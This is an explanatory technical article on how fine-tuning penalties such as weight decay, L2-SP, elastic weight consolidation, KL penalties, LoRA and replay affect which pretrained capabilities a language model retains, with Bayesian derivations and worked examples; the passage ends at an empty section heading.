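# How regularisation in fine-tuning affects which pretrained capabilities a language model keeps

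## What fine-tuning changes, and the penalties used to limit it

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained language model further, usually on a much smaller and more specialised set of texts. It can turn a general model into a coding assistant, for example, or teach it to answer in a fixed format. A well-known side effect is that the model can get worse at things the new texts don't cover. Regularisation means adding something to training that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Several kinds of regularisation can limit this loss, but they do not all protect the same capabilities.

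A language model has a very large number of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights, written together as θ. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining adjusts θ on an enormous corpus so that the tokens that really come next get high probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | the text before yₜ)

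Each training step computes the gradient ∇L(θ), a list of how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and then moves the weights a little way downhill:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η scales each update. Optimisers used in practice, such as AdamW, rescale the gradient separately for each weight, but the update has the same basic form.

Fine-tuning repeats these steps from the pretrained weights, θ0, with a loss that comes only from the new data and has no term for what the model learned before. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) explains that weights that mattered for an old task change to suit the new one, and knowledge of the old task can be lost abruptly, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The paper also argues that, because many different settings of the weights perform equally well, a network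 with parameters to spare probably has a good solution to the new task near its solution to the old one. Plain gradient descent does not specifically favour that nearby solution.

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on about 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers. They tracked its average score on three multiple-choice tests unrelated to programming: HellaSwag (picking the plausible continuation of an everyday scene), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and ARC-Challenge (grade-school science). The average was 0.595 after one pass over the data and 0.414 after sixteen, while guessing would score about 0.33. Their gentlest training runs stayed near 0.65 after one pass, which is probably close to where the model began. Sixteen passes is a lot, but the average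 had already fallen to 0.512 after four.

### Penalties on the weights

The simplest remedy adds a term to the loss, so that training minimises L(θ) + λR(θ). The penalty R grows as the model moves away from some anchor, and λ sets how much that matters. (Each such penalty also amounts to a prior belief about where good weights lie.)

Weight decay is the oldest of these. It adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss or, in the "decoupled" form common in modern optimisers, shrinks the weights directly at each step:

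θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fixed fraction per step, pulling the weights toward zero, which is far from θ0. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) estimates that this drift takes around 1/(ηλ) steps. With a learning rate η of 10⁻⁵ and λ = 0.1, that is a million steps, so a fine-tune of a few thousand steps would shrink the weights by well under one per cent. Drift large enough to matter is likely to hurt retention. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports more forgetting under weight decay in a network that trains on one part of an image at a time, and suggests that the easiest way to shrink the weights is to degrade the part of the image outside the current data.

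The obvious repair is to move the anchor. He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, set the two formulas side by side; the second, the L2 penalty toward the pretrained weights (L2-SP), is

(λ/2)‖θ − θ0‖²

It charges the model for the squared distance it has travelled from where it started, whichever way it went.

That last property is also its weakness, because some weights matter far more to the old abilities than others. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, gives each weight its own price:

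(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ0ᵢ)²

Fᵢ is the Fisher information of weight i, which is the average, over earlier data, of the squared derivative of the model's log-probability with respect to that weight. When Fᵢ is large, a small change to the weight noticeably changes the output probabilities. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs tying the weights to their old values, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter. Setting every Fᵢ to 1 gives the L2 penalty toward the pretrained weights, and *A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting* (2026) builds its L2 baseline this way.

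EWC estimates F from earlier data, which for a language model means the pretraining corpus, and people who fine-tune someone else's model mostly do not have it. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) estimates F from 100 batches of DCLM, a web-text corpus, using text that the model did not see in pretraining. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, also lacked the pretraining data and used a sample of questions the model could already answer. Both count as EWC, but the first protects the weights that matter for general web text, while the second protects those that matter for the sampled questions.

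### Penalties on the outputs, low-rank updates and replay

A KL penalty ignores the weights and watches what the model does. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions p and q over tokens v is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

which is zero when they agree and grows as they part. The penalty averages this over a set of contexts x, with the pretrained model as the usual reference:

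λ · Eₓ[ KL( p_θ0(· | x) ‖ p_θ(· | x) ) ]

Some methods swap the two distributions in the KL penalty. The penalty lets the weights move any distance as long as the predictions stay the same on the contexts where it is computed, so the choice of contexts matters a great deal. For a model that fills in blanked-out words, He and colleagues computed the penalty on text from the pretraining corpus. A KL penalty computed only on programming questions constrains the model's answers about history only to the extent that both rely on the same mechanisms in the model.

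Self-distillation is the same idea with an earlier frozen copy of the same model as the reference (the "teacher"):

L(θ) + λ · KL( p_teacher ‖ p_θ )

Kaplan and colleagues first train the model for one epoch (one pass over the data) on questions it can already answer, which teaches it little beyond the question-and-answer format. They freeze a copy of this model, then continue training with new facts mixed in and a penalty, weighted at λ = 1, for drifting from the frozen copy. They compute the penalty on the fine-tuning batch, so it needs no old data. Because the frozen copy has already learned the question-and-answer format, the penalty does not push the model away from that format.

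LoRA (low-rank adaptation) has no penalty term. It freezes each chosen pretrained weight matrix W0 and trains only a correction to it:

W = W0 + s·BA

In the LoRA update sBA, B is a d × r matrix, A is an r × k matrix, and s is a fixed scale. The rank r is much smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the pretrained model. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix and r = 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. LoRA limits the rank of the change but not its size, so the fine-tuned weights can still end up far from the pretrained ones.

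Replay mixes text like that used in pretraining into the fine-tuning data and leaves the loss function unchanged. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* replaces 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the fine-tuning tokens with web text. Every batch then includes some gradient from the older kind of text, and an update that worsens the model's predictions on that text raises the training loss. Kirkpatrick and colleagues objected in 2016 that the store of old examples must grow with the number of tasks. For language models, a more common problem is that the original corpus is private, so other text has to be used in its place. With a fixed token budget, each replayed token also displaces a token of the new task.

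These methods differ in what they keep the model close to, which directions they restrict, and how strongly they restrict them. A direction here means a particular combination of changes to many weights.

| Method | Anchor | Directions held | What sets the strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Zero | All, equally | λ and the learning rate |
| L2 penalty toward the pretrained weights | θ0 | All, equally | λ |
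| EWC | θ0 | Those with high Fisher information on the chosen earlier data | λ and each Fᵢ |
| KL penalty | Outputs of a reference model, usually the pretrained one | Those that change the outputs on the chosen contexts | λ |
| Self-distillation | Outputs of an earlier frozen copy | Those that change the outputs on the chosen contexts | λ |
| LoRA | The frozen matrices W0 | Any change of rank above r, ruled out entirely | r, and more loosely s |
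| Replay | None; old-style text does the work | Those that raise the loss on the replayed text | Share of replayed tokens |

People also combine these methods. *When Synthetic Data Hurts* (2026) applies both an L2 penalty and EWC to LoRA's parameters. It also tries keeping the model's internal embeddings of its inputs close to those of a frozen copy.

In the last column, λ means something different in each row. The EWC runs in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* sweep λ from 1,000 to 40,000 because their Fisher values are unnormalised, while Kaplan and colleagues use 1 for self-distillation. We can't tell from these values which model is more tightly constrained, so a fair comparison has to use each method's effect on the model.

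### Measuring retention

The usual measure is accuracy on held-out tests of abilities that the fine-tuning data did not cover. This is close to what users care about, but the result depends heavily on the kind of test. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, another open model, and checked nine prior abilities. Most of the drop, including the catastrophic part, came from tests where the model has to write code, mathematics, answers that follow instructions, or responses to harmful requests. Multiple-choice scores fell comparatively little. A multiple-choice test only measures which of a few given options the model rates highest, and a model can keep that ranking while its free-form answers get much worse.

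Measured forgetting also depends on the baseline. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, its accuracy on facts outside the training set ended 2.6 points below its starting value and 7.4 points below the highest value reached in any of their runs. Early training probably raises accuracy by teaching the model how to answer, and this gain offsets some of the forgetting in a before-and-after comparison.

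A second measure of forgetting is the loss on pretraining text. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained small GPT-2 models on OpenWebText, a public web corpus, and measured forgetting by the loss on unseen text from that corpus. This measure needs no test questions and detects small changes. But it averages over all the text, so a model can lose a rare skill with little change in the loss, and a shift in style can raise the loss even if the model loses no facts.

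Both of these measure outputs, whereas a probe is a simple classifier, often linear, that predicts some piece of information, such as the right answer to a question, from the model's internal activations. If the probe succeeds where the model now fails, this is behavioural suppression: the model has stopped producing something its representations still support. If the probe also fails, that suggests representational loss, though a linear probe can miss information encoded nonlinearly. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* reports that behaviour can degrade before representations do. Even when a probe succeeds, the model may not use the information the probe extracts.

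The last measure is how quickly the model relearns a lost ability when briefly trained on it. If the ability returns in a few steps, while a model that never had it would need thousands, then much of it was still in the weights. The comparison is essential because some things are quick to learn from scratch.

The quality of a fine-tuned model's written answers can collapse while its multiple-choice scores barely fall and a probe still recovers the relevant information perfectly from its activations. How much the model has forgotten therefore depends on the measure used.

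### The learning–forgetting curve

A model left at its initial weights forgets nothing, as *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) points out. Any method that slows training will therefore look good on retention because the model has changed less. The standard way to account for this is a learning–forgetting curve, which plots forgetting against success on the new task for many runs of each method, so that methods can be compared at equal learning.

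Biderman and colleagues' LoRA experiments show why it is needed. In another part of their study, they trained Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code. They measured learning with HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, and retention with the average score on the same three multiple-choice tests.

| Run | Learning (HumanEval) | Retention (average of three tests) |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16, 20 billion tokens | 0.162 | 0.635 |
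| Full fine-tuning, 20 billion tokens | 0.263 | 0.545 |
| Full fine-tuning, 1 billion tokens | 0.172 | 0.625 |

In the first two rows, LoRA keeps 0.09 more of the old ability than full fine-tuning, but nearly nine tenths of that gap is due to LoRA learning less. Full fine-tuning that stops after one billion tokens has already learned slightly more than LoRA ever does, and its retention is only 0.01 lower. Some of LoRA's advantage may be real. At rank 256, it reaches 0.224 on HumanEval with retention of 0.617, while full fine-tuning at four billion tokens reaches 0.218 with retention of 0.599.

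Changing the learning rate, like changing the training length, moves a model along the curve between learning and forgetting. Liu and colleagues tried a range of learning rates for both LoRA and full fine-tuning. For every LoRA checkpoint, they found a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. When they kept only the learning rate that was best for the new task, they reproduced the earlier result in LoRA's favour. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), however, finds that LoRA forgets less when both methods fit the new task equally well, but more at large learning rates.

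The learning rate alone can produce differences as large as those between methods. Joshi and colleagues compared two settings of ordinary fine-tuning on a tool-use task. The run with the lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points less on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of the prior abilities. The tool-use test has 97 questions, so the 1.03-point difference is about one question. However, *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that simply lowering the rate under a standard schedule reduces new-task accuracy too much. Batch size may explain part of the disagreement, because smaller batches give a run with a low learning rate more steps in the same number of epochs.

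The curve also depends on what is measured as learning. In one experiment, Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers (which move information between tokens) and froze the rest of the network. The model kept 93 per cent accuracy on held-out known facts, against 78 per cent under ordinary fine-tuning, but it learned only 1 per cent of the new facts in its training data, against about 95 per cent. It did pick up the question-and-answer format, so this method suits someone who wants to teach only the format, but not someone who wants the model to learn the new facts.

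## Regularisers as priors: the Bayesian derivation

A penalty on the weights has the same mathematical form as a belief, held before seeing the new data, about which weights are plausible. In Bayesian statistics such a belief is a prior, p(θ). Bayes' rule combines it with the likelihood p(D | θ), the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to the data D:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The result, p(θ | D), is the posterior. Taking logarithms and reversing the signs gives

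−log p(θ | D) = −log p(D | θ) − log p(θ) + log p(D)

The first term on the right is the training loss L(θ), because a model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. The last term does not involve θ. The weights that minimise L(θ) + λR(θ) are therefore the weights with the highest posterior probability under the prior

p(θ) ∝ exp(−λR(θ))

Finding them is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation.

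### Gaussian priors on the weights

Suppose the prior for each weight is an independent Gaussian with mean mᵢ and variance σ². Then

−log p(θ) = (1/2σ²) Σᵢ (θᵢ − mᵢ)² + constant

which is a squared penalty with λ = 1/σ². Setting every mean to zero gives the L2 form of weight decay, and setting the means to the pretrained weights gives L2-SP. A large λ corresponds to a small variance, and so to a confident belief.

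In practice, the prior usually depends on the size of the dataset, because training code divides the summed loss L(θ) by the number of tokens n. Minimising L(θ)/n + (λ/2)‖θ‖² is the same as minimising L(θ) + (nλ/2)‖θ‖², so the prior variance is 1/(nλ). With λ = 0.1, the prior has a standard deviation of 0.01 for a dataset of 100,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of ten million. Collecting more data without changing λ therefore narrows the prior, which fits poorly with the Bayesian interpretation of a prior as a belief held before seeing the data.

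Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2024), in *Transfer Learning with Informative Priors*, describe several fine-tuning methods as MAP estimation with the same likelihood and different Gaussian priors. In ordinary fine-tuning with weight decay, the prior mean is zero, and pretraining only sets the optimiser's starting point, which is not part of the MAP problem. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) observe in *Pre-Train Your Loss* that a good optimiser should reach the same solution from any start, unless there are separate minima with equal training loss.

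Taken literally, weight decay corresponds to a prior that ignores pretraining. Under this zero-mean prior, the pretrained weights are no more plausible than random weights with the same norm. If a model were fine-tuned on chemistry questions, any weight that the chemistry data did not constrain would be zero at the MAP solution, and the model would lose the abilities that depended on it. Real fine-tuned models keep much of their pretrained ability because training stops long before reaching the MAP solution.

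Moving the prior's mean to θ0 removes this problem. This gives the L2-SP penalty, which *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) proposed as the standard baseline for fine-tuning image networks. The paper found L2-SP much more effective than the usual L2 penalty, and still useful with early stopping.

### From the pretraining posterior to EWC

L2-SP has a sensible centre, but its prior has the same width for every weight. Bayes' rule also supplies the widths. Call the pretraining data D1 and the fine-tuning data D2. If the two are independent once θ is known, then

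p(θ | D1, D2) ∝ p(D2 | θ) p(θ | D1)

The posterior from pretraining, p(θ | D1), becomes the prior for fine-tuning, and the result is the same as learning from both datasets at once. If p(θ | D1) were available exactly, fine-tuning would not need the old data. But it is a distribution over billions of dimensions, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the Laplace approximation to replace it with a Gaussian. *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Huszár, 2017) gives the fuller derivation.

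Write g(θ) for −log p(θ | D1) and expand it around the pretrained weights:

g(θ) ≈ g(θ0) + ∇g(θ0)ᵀ(θ − θ0) + ½ (θ − θ0)ᵀ H (θ − θ0)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of g at θ0. If pretraining ended at a minimum of g, the gradient term is zero, and the remaining terms are the negative logarithm of a Gaussian centred on θ0, with H as its precision (the inverse of its covariance). High curvature in some direction means that the pretraining data left little uncertainty about the parameters along that direction.

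The Hessian is too expensive to compute, so the next step approximates it as

H ≈ N1 F + λ_prior I

where N1 is the number of independent observations in the pretraining data, F is the Fisher information matrix, and λ_prior comes from any weight decay used in pretraining. Discarding everything off the diagonal of F leaves a separate price for each weight, and the fine-tuning objective becomes

L_new(θ) + ½ Σᵢ (N1 Fᵢ + λ_prior)(θᵢ − θ0ᵢ)²

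EWC is this formula with λ_prior set to zero and N1 replaced by an adjustable λ. This replacement departs greatly from Bayes' rule. For a model pretrained on a trillion tokens, N1 would be enormous, even after discounting for dependence between tokens in the same document. If λ were that large, a narrow fine-tune could hardly move any weight with appreciable Fisher information.

The term λ_prior adds stiffness around θ0, even though the original prior was centred on zero. This is because the pull of weight decay toward zero exactly balances the pull of the pretraining data at the end of pretraining, and the expansion around θ0 includes both. Applying weight decay again during fine-tuning therefore counts the original prior twice, and the second time there is no pretraining data to balance it. The released code for *Pre-Train Your Loss* applied weight decay on top of a prior learned from pretraining.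 Harvey and colleagues found this double prior and removed it.

Huszár identified a different kind of double counting, which appears with a third stage of training. Kirkpatrick and colleagues add a new penalty after each task, anchored at the current weights. But the weights reached after task B already reflect the penalty anchored at the task A weights, so keeping a separate penalty for each task counts the data from A twice.

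The effect appears even with a single weight, θ. Suppose task A's loss is ½θ² and task B's is ½(θ − 1)². Training on A gives θ = 0. Training on B with the correct penalty for A minimises ½(θ − 1)² + ½θ², which gives θ = 0.5, the best compromise between the two tasks. Before task C, the prior should therefore be centred at 0.5 with a precision of 2. Adding a separate penalty for each task, ½θ² + ½(θ − 0.5)², gives the right precision but puts the centre at 0.25, halfway back to task A's optimum.

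Huszár's remedy is to keep one penalty, anchored at the most recent weights, and to add up the Fisher information from all earlier tasks:

½ Σᵢ (λ_A F_A,ᵢ + λ_B F_B,ᵢ + λ_prior)(θᵢ − θ_B,ᵢ)²

This also keeps storage constant as tasks accumulate. He notes that tuning λ separately for each task can partly hide the bias toward earlier tasks, so experiments may never reveal it. The correction matters for language models because many have already been instruction-tuned before a narrow fine-tune begins. The anchor should then be the instruction-tuned weights, with Fisher information from both the pretraining text and the instruction data.

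### Priors on the outputs

A KL penalty can also act as a prior, in this case over what the model writes. The clearest derivation comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model generates texts and training makes texts with a high reward more likely. Write π(x) for the probability that the model generates a complete text x, π0(x) for the pretrained model's probability, and r(x) for the reward. Maximising the expected reward alone pushes all the probability onto the text with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward function. The usual objective therefore includes a KL penalty:

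J(π) = E_{x∼π}[r(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π0)

To find the optimum, define a new distribution

π*(x) = π0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging its logarithm gives r(x) = β[log π*(x) − log π0(x) + log Z]. Substituting this into J cancels the terms in log π0 and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on π, so J is highest when the divergence is zero, which means π = π*. The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. If r(x) is the log-probability that a reader finds x inoffensive, and β = 1, then π* is the pretrained model's distribution over texts, conditional on the reader finding the text inoffensive.

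For any two texts a and b, the optimum satisfies

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π0(a)/π0(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

With β = 0.1 and a reward difference of 1, the odds change by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A text that was 10,000 times less likely than its rival becomes about 2.2 times more likely. With β = 1, the same reward difference changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7. If two texts have equal reward, this factor is 1 for any β, so their odds stay as pretraining left them. Their absolute probabilities can still fall, because texts with higher reward take up more of the total probability.

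Supervised fine-tuning usually has no reward, and the penalty often runs in the other direction, KL(p_θ0 ‖ p_θ). Its optimum is a mixture. If q gives the frequencies of the next token in the fine-tuning data for some context, the best prediction in that context is

p = (q + λ p_θ0) / (1 + λ)

The penalty has the same effect as adding λ imaginary tokens, drawn from the pretrained model, for each real token. Tokens that never appear in the data for a given context keep their pretrained odds relative to one another, as texts with equal reward do in reinforcement learning.

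Both results assume that training can set each output probability freely. A real network produces all its outputs with the same weights, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that no setting of those weights may produce π*. Raising the probability of a polite reply can therefore shift the odds between two equally rewarded answers to a history question. How closely the model approaches the target fixed by the prior depends on the network and the optimiser. Rejection sampling, which discards unacceptable texts and draws again from the pretrained model, can target the same kind of distribution without changing any weights, so it causes no forgetting.

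Korbak and colleagues argue that the method works because of the KL term, since reward maximisation without it makes the model degenerate, while methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. They acknowledge that their account does not explain why reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence in an earlier experiment, and that it gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that explicit KL penalties often make little practical difference compared with stopping at a chosen KL threshold, but expresses doubt that the formal result holds when training is stopped this way.

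### Objections to the Bayesian reading

The derivation for weight decay assumes that the optimiser minimises the penalised loss. With plain gradient descent it does, since

θ − η(∇L(θ) + λθ) = (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L(θ)

and adding the L2 penalty is the same as shrinking the weights. Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW builds, divides each weight's gradient by √v̂ᵢ + ε, where v̂ᵢ is a running average of that weight's squared gradients and ε is a tiny constant. If the L2 penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides its gradient too, so weights with large gradients decay less. AdamW's decoupled decay avoids this division. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives λ = 0.1 as the typical value for language models.

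AdamW therefore does not solve the MAP problem for a fixed zero-mean Gaussian. Its updates come to rest where

∂L/∂θᵢ + λ(√v̂ᵢ + ε) θᵢ = 0

whereas the MAP solution satisfies ∂L/∂θᵢ + λθᵢ = 0. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017), the paper that introduced AdamW, proves that the two forms differ for adaptive optimisers. It also shows that if the scaling factors were fixed, decoupled decay would match an L2 penalty with a different strength for each weight. In real training those factors come from gradients on the fine-tuning data and keep changing. The corresponding "prior" would be tightest on the weights with the largest recent gradients, so it would depend on the very data it is meant to precede.

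A prior on weights also depends on how the network is parameterised. Suppose a unit passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise, and its one incoming and one outgoing weight both equal 1 after pretraining. Multiplying the incoming weight by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 leaves every output unchanged, so the model loses no capabilities. But the sum of squares that weight decay penalises rises from 2 to 100.01, and the squared distance from the pretrained weights, which L2-SP penalises, rises from 0 to 81.81.

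LoRA raises the same issue, because a penalty on its two factors is not generally equivalent to a penalty on their product. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, compared the two on a sequence of image-classification tasks, using Huszár's single penalty. Accuracy after the last task was 87.9 per cent when they estimated Fisher information for the product, 86.4 per cent when they estimated it for each factor separately, and 83.0 per cent without a penalty.

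KL penalties avoid this difficulty, since output probabilities do not depend on how the weights are written. For small changes, moreover,

KL(p_θ0 ‖ p_θ) ≈ ½ (θ − θ0)ᵀ F (θ − θ0)

if the average is over the same contexts as F. An EWC penalty with the full Fisher matrix is thus a local approximation to a KL penalty on the earlier data. Keeping only the diagonal preserves its value when someone rescales individual weights, but not when someone mixes them.

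Normalisation complicates the interpretation of weight decay as a prior. Many networks rescale a layer's output to a standard size, so multiplying all of that layer's weights w by a positive constant c doesn't change the predictions. A prior that favours small weights then carries no information about what the layer computes. Decay still affects training, because the gradient at cw is 1/c times the gradient at w. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the size of a step relative to the weights is proportional to η/‖w‖². Shrinking the weights therefore mainly raises the effective learning rate, which would tend to increase forgetting. The effect is small in a short fine-tune, since shrinking the weights by one per cent raises the effective rate by about two per cent, but it matters more in long training runs. In language models, the invariance is often only approximate. *Correction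 of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) discusses AdamC, an optimiser that treats every linear layer except the output layer as normalised and scales the decay coefficient with the learning rate. AdamC keeps the sizes of weights and gradients steadier than AdamW does.

The diagonal Fisher estimate is probably the weakest part of EWC. Some simplification is unavoidable, because a full Fisher matrix for seven billion weights would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, but the diagonal estimate ignores interactions between weights. Suppose a model's predictions depend only on the sum of k weights, and the loss rises by half the squared change in that sum. Moving all k weights up by 1 raises the loss by k²/2, while the diagonal estimate gives only k/2. The diagonal estimate also penalises moving one weight up and another down by the same amount, which leaves the loss unchanged. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues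 (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, try richer approximations that keep some of these interactions within and between LoRA's two factors.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their estimate of which weights matter by adding random noise to the weights of a network that played the Atari game Breakout and recording its score. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher information did less damage than noise spread evenly, so the estimate does contain useful information. They then added noise only in directions that should have had no effect according to the estimate, but the score fell as much as it had with noise concentrated on low-Fisher weights. They concluded that the method is overconfident about which weights are unimportant, and called its reliance on a point estimate of the posterior's variance a "significant weakness".

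Replacing the Hessian with the Fisher matrix is doubtful for a separate reason. Huszár justifies it by assuming near-perfect predictions on the earlier task, which no language model achieves because several next words are often plausible. The approximation also works if the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, which is closer to how a good language model behaves but still not exact. The Laplace approximation also requires θ0 to be a minimum, but developers may stop pretraining before reaching one because the compute budget runs out.

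Finally, MAP estimation reduces the posterior to its highest point, which can be unlike a typical draw. A zero-mean Gaussian peaks at zero, but with d weights, each with standard deviation σ, a typical draw lies about σ√d away. For seven billion weights, that is more than 80,000 standard deviations. A fully Bayesian method would average the predictions of many models drawn from the posterior, whereas a fine-tuned language model is normally a single set of weights. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues averaged ten draws for small image networks and beat the MAP estimate at every dataset size they tried, using roughly five times the compute for training and ten times as much per prediction.

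### Learned priors in practice

Despite these approximations, a prior learned from pretraining could still be useful, and Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues argued for one. They continued pretraining an image network, recorded its weights along the way, and fitted a Gaussian to them. Its covariance combined a diagonal part with a low-rank part that captured a few important directions in which the weights varied together. They then used this Gaussian as the prior for a new task.

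Several of their checks supported the idea. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, moving the weights along the five leading directions of the learned covariance raised the test loss less than moving them in random directions. The learned covariance also gave better accuracy than a prior with equal variances around θ0. Accuracy was much lower without the low-rank part, which leaves a diagonal prior of the kind EWC uses. It levelled off after they added a small number of directions.

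The prior worked well only after they widened it, multiplying the covariance by a factor chosen on held-out data from the new task. Sequential Bayes would not rescale the covariance, but it assumes that both datasets come from the same distribution. More pretraining data narrows the posterior around the best weights for the old task, which does not make the best weights for the new task equally certain. The very large N1 in EWC causes the same problem, and the solution there is also a tuned hyperparameter. Tuning for accuracy on the new task may well make the prior too wide for good retention.

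Harvey and colleagues set out to extend these results to medical images and found that much of the advantage disappeared. For CIFAR-10 with 1,000 training images, the original paper had reported 64 per cent accuracy for ordinary fine-tuning and 73 per cent for MAP estimation with the learned prior. With careful tuning, ordinary fine-tuning reached 80.9 per cent. They also corrected an error in the original code, which had scaled the two parts of the covariance differently. Their results, as percentage accuracy averaged over three training sets, were:

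| Prior | CIFAR-10, 1,000 images | Flowers, 1,020 images | Pets, 370 images | Aircraft, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on zero, equal variances | 80.9 | 87.9 | 54.8 | 40.6 |
| Centred on θ0, equal variances | 81.9 | 88.6 | 55.5 | 51.3 |
| Centred on θ0, learned covariance | 83.5 | 88.4 | 57.4 | 50.9 |

Moving the centre to θ0 made a large difference on aircraft and little elsewhere. The learned covariance added about two points on CIFAR-10 and pets, and nothing on the other two. Harvey and colleagues also examined the proposed explanation that a learned prior brings the minimum of the training loss closer to that of the test loss. Across three CIFAR-10 training sets, the learned prior did this on one, made little difference on another and did the opposite on the third. Their best guess is that the original comparison did not tune ordinary fine-tuning enough. They did not test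 averaging over the posterior, but their ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 matched or beat the averaged results in the original paper.

Both papers evaluated priors by accuracy on the new task. A prior can improve that accuracy by preventing overfitting to a few hundred images, so an improvement does not show that the prior protects the right pretrained abilities.

Later work has kept the framework more readily than the particular prior. *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (2025) treats weight decay, L2-SP and the learned covariance as one family of Gaussian priors. *On-the-Fly Fine-Tuning of Foundational Neural Network Potentials* (2025), which fine-tunes models of atomic interactions, rejects the learned covariance as impractical because someone would have to build it during pretraining. The same obstacle applies to most published language models. Sliwa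 and colleagues work around it by estimating curvature from a small amount of substitute data, and suggest that developers could release such estimates with their models.

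## What the equations predict about retention

Any smooth loss is approximately quadratic over short distances, and a quadratic loss can be solved by hand. The solution shows which abilities each penalty should protect.

Consider one direction in weight space, and let θ be the model's position along it. The fine-tuning loss is lowest at a target t, and its curvature h sets how steeply the loss rises on either side. A penalty of strength λ pulls toward an anchor a. Training then minimises

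½h(θ − t)² + ½λ(θ − a)²

The slope is zero where h(θ − t) + λ(θ − a) = 0, which gives

θ = (ht + λa) / (h + λ)

This is an average of the target and the anchor, weighted by h and λ. For EWC, λF replaces λ, where F is the Fisher information in that direction.

Suppose that pretraining left θ at 1 and that λ = 0.1. The new data may pull the weight toward 0 (a contested direction), favour leaving it at 1 (a supported direction), or have no effect on it (an unused direction). If training runs until nothing changes, θ ends at these values:

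| Direction | No penalty | Weight decay | L2-SP | EWC, F = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused (h = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Weakly contested (h = 0.01, t = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Strongly contested (h = 1, t = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Weakly supported (h = 0.01, t = 1) | 1 | 0.09 | 1 | 1 |
| Strongly supported (h = 1, t = 1) | 1 | 0.91 | 1 | 1 |

Weight decay, given enough time, removes whatever the new data do not actively support, however important it was in pretraining.

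L2-SP and unpenalised fine-tuning both preserve the unused directions, because the gradient there is zero. The benefit of L2-SP is in the weakly contested directions, where it keeps 0.91 of the pretrained value and unpenalised training keeps none. In strongly contested directions L2-SP keeps almost nothing, even if many old abilities depend on them.

Under EWC, how much of a direction's old value survives depends on how its importance, F, compares with the pull of the new data, h. A contested direction keeps half its old value when λF = h. The loss on the old abilities rises by about ½F(θ − 1)². For the strongly contested direction with F = 10, that increase is 4.1 under L2-SP and 1.25 under EWC. The EWC increase is largest at this value of F, because less important directions move further but affect the loss less, and more important ones hardly move. EWC should therefore do the most damage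 to abilities of moderate importance.

These predictions assume a good estimate of F. If the earlier data don't use an ability, its estimated F is close to zero, and EWC lets retention fall to 0 even in a weakly contested direction, where L2-SP would have kept 0.91. A KL penalty has the same weakness because, for small changes, it behaves like EWC with the full Fisher matrix computed on the chosen contexts. Both methods should preserve abilities covered by the chosen text better than L2-SP does, but may preserve other abilities less well.

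### How long weight decay takes

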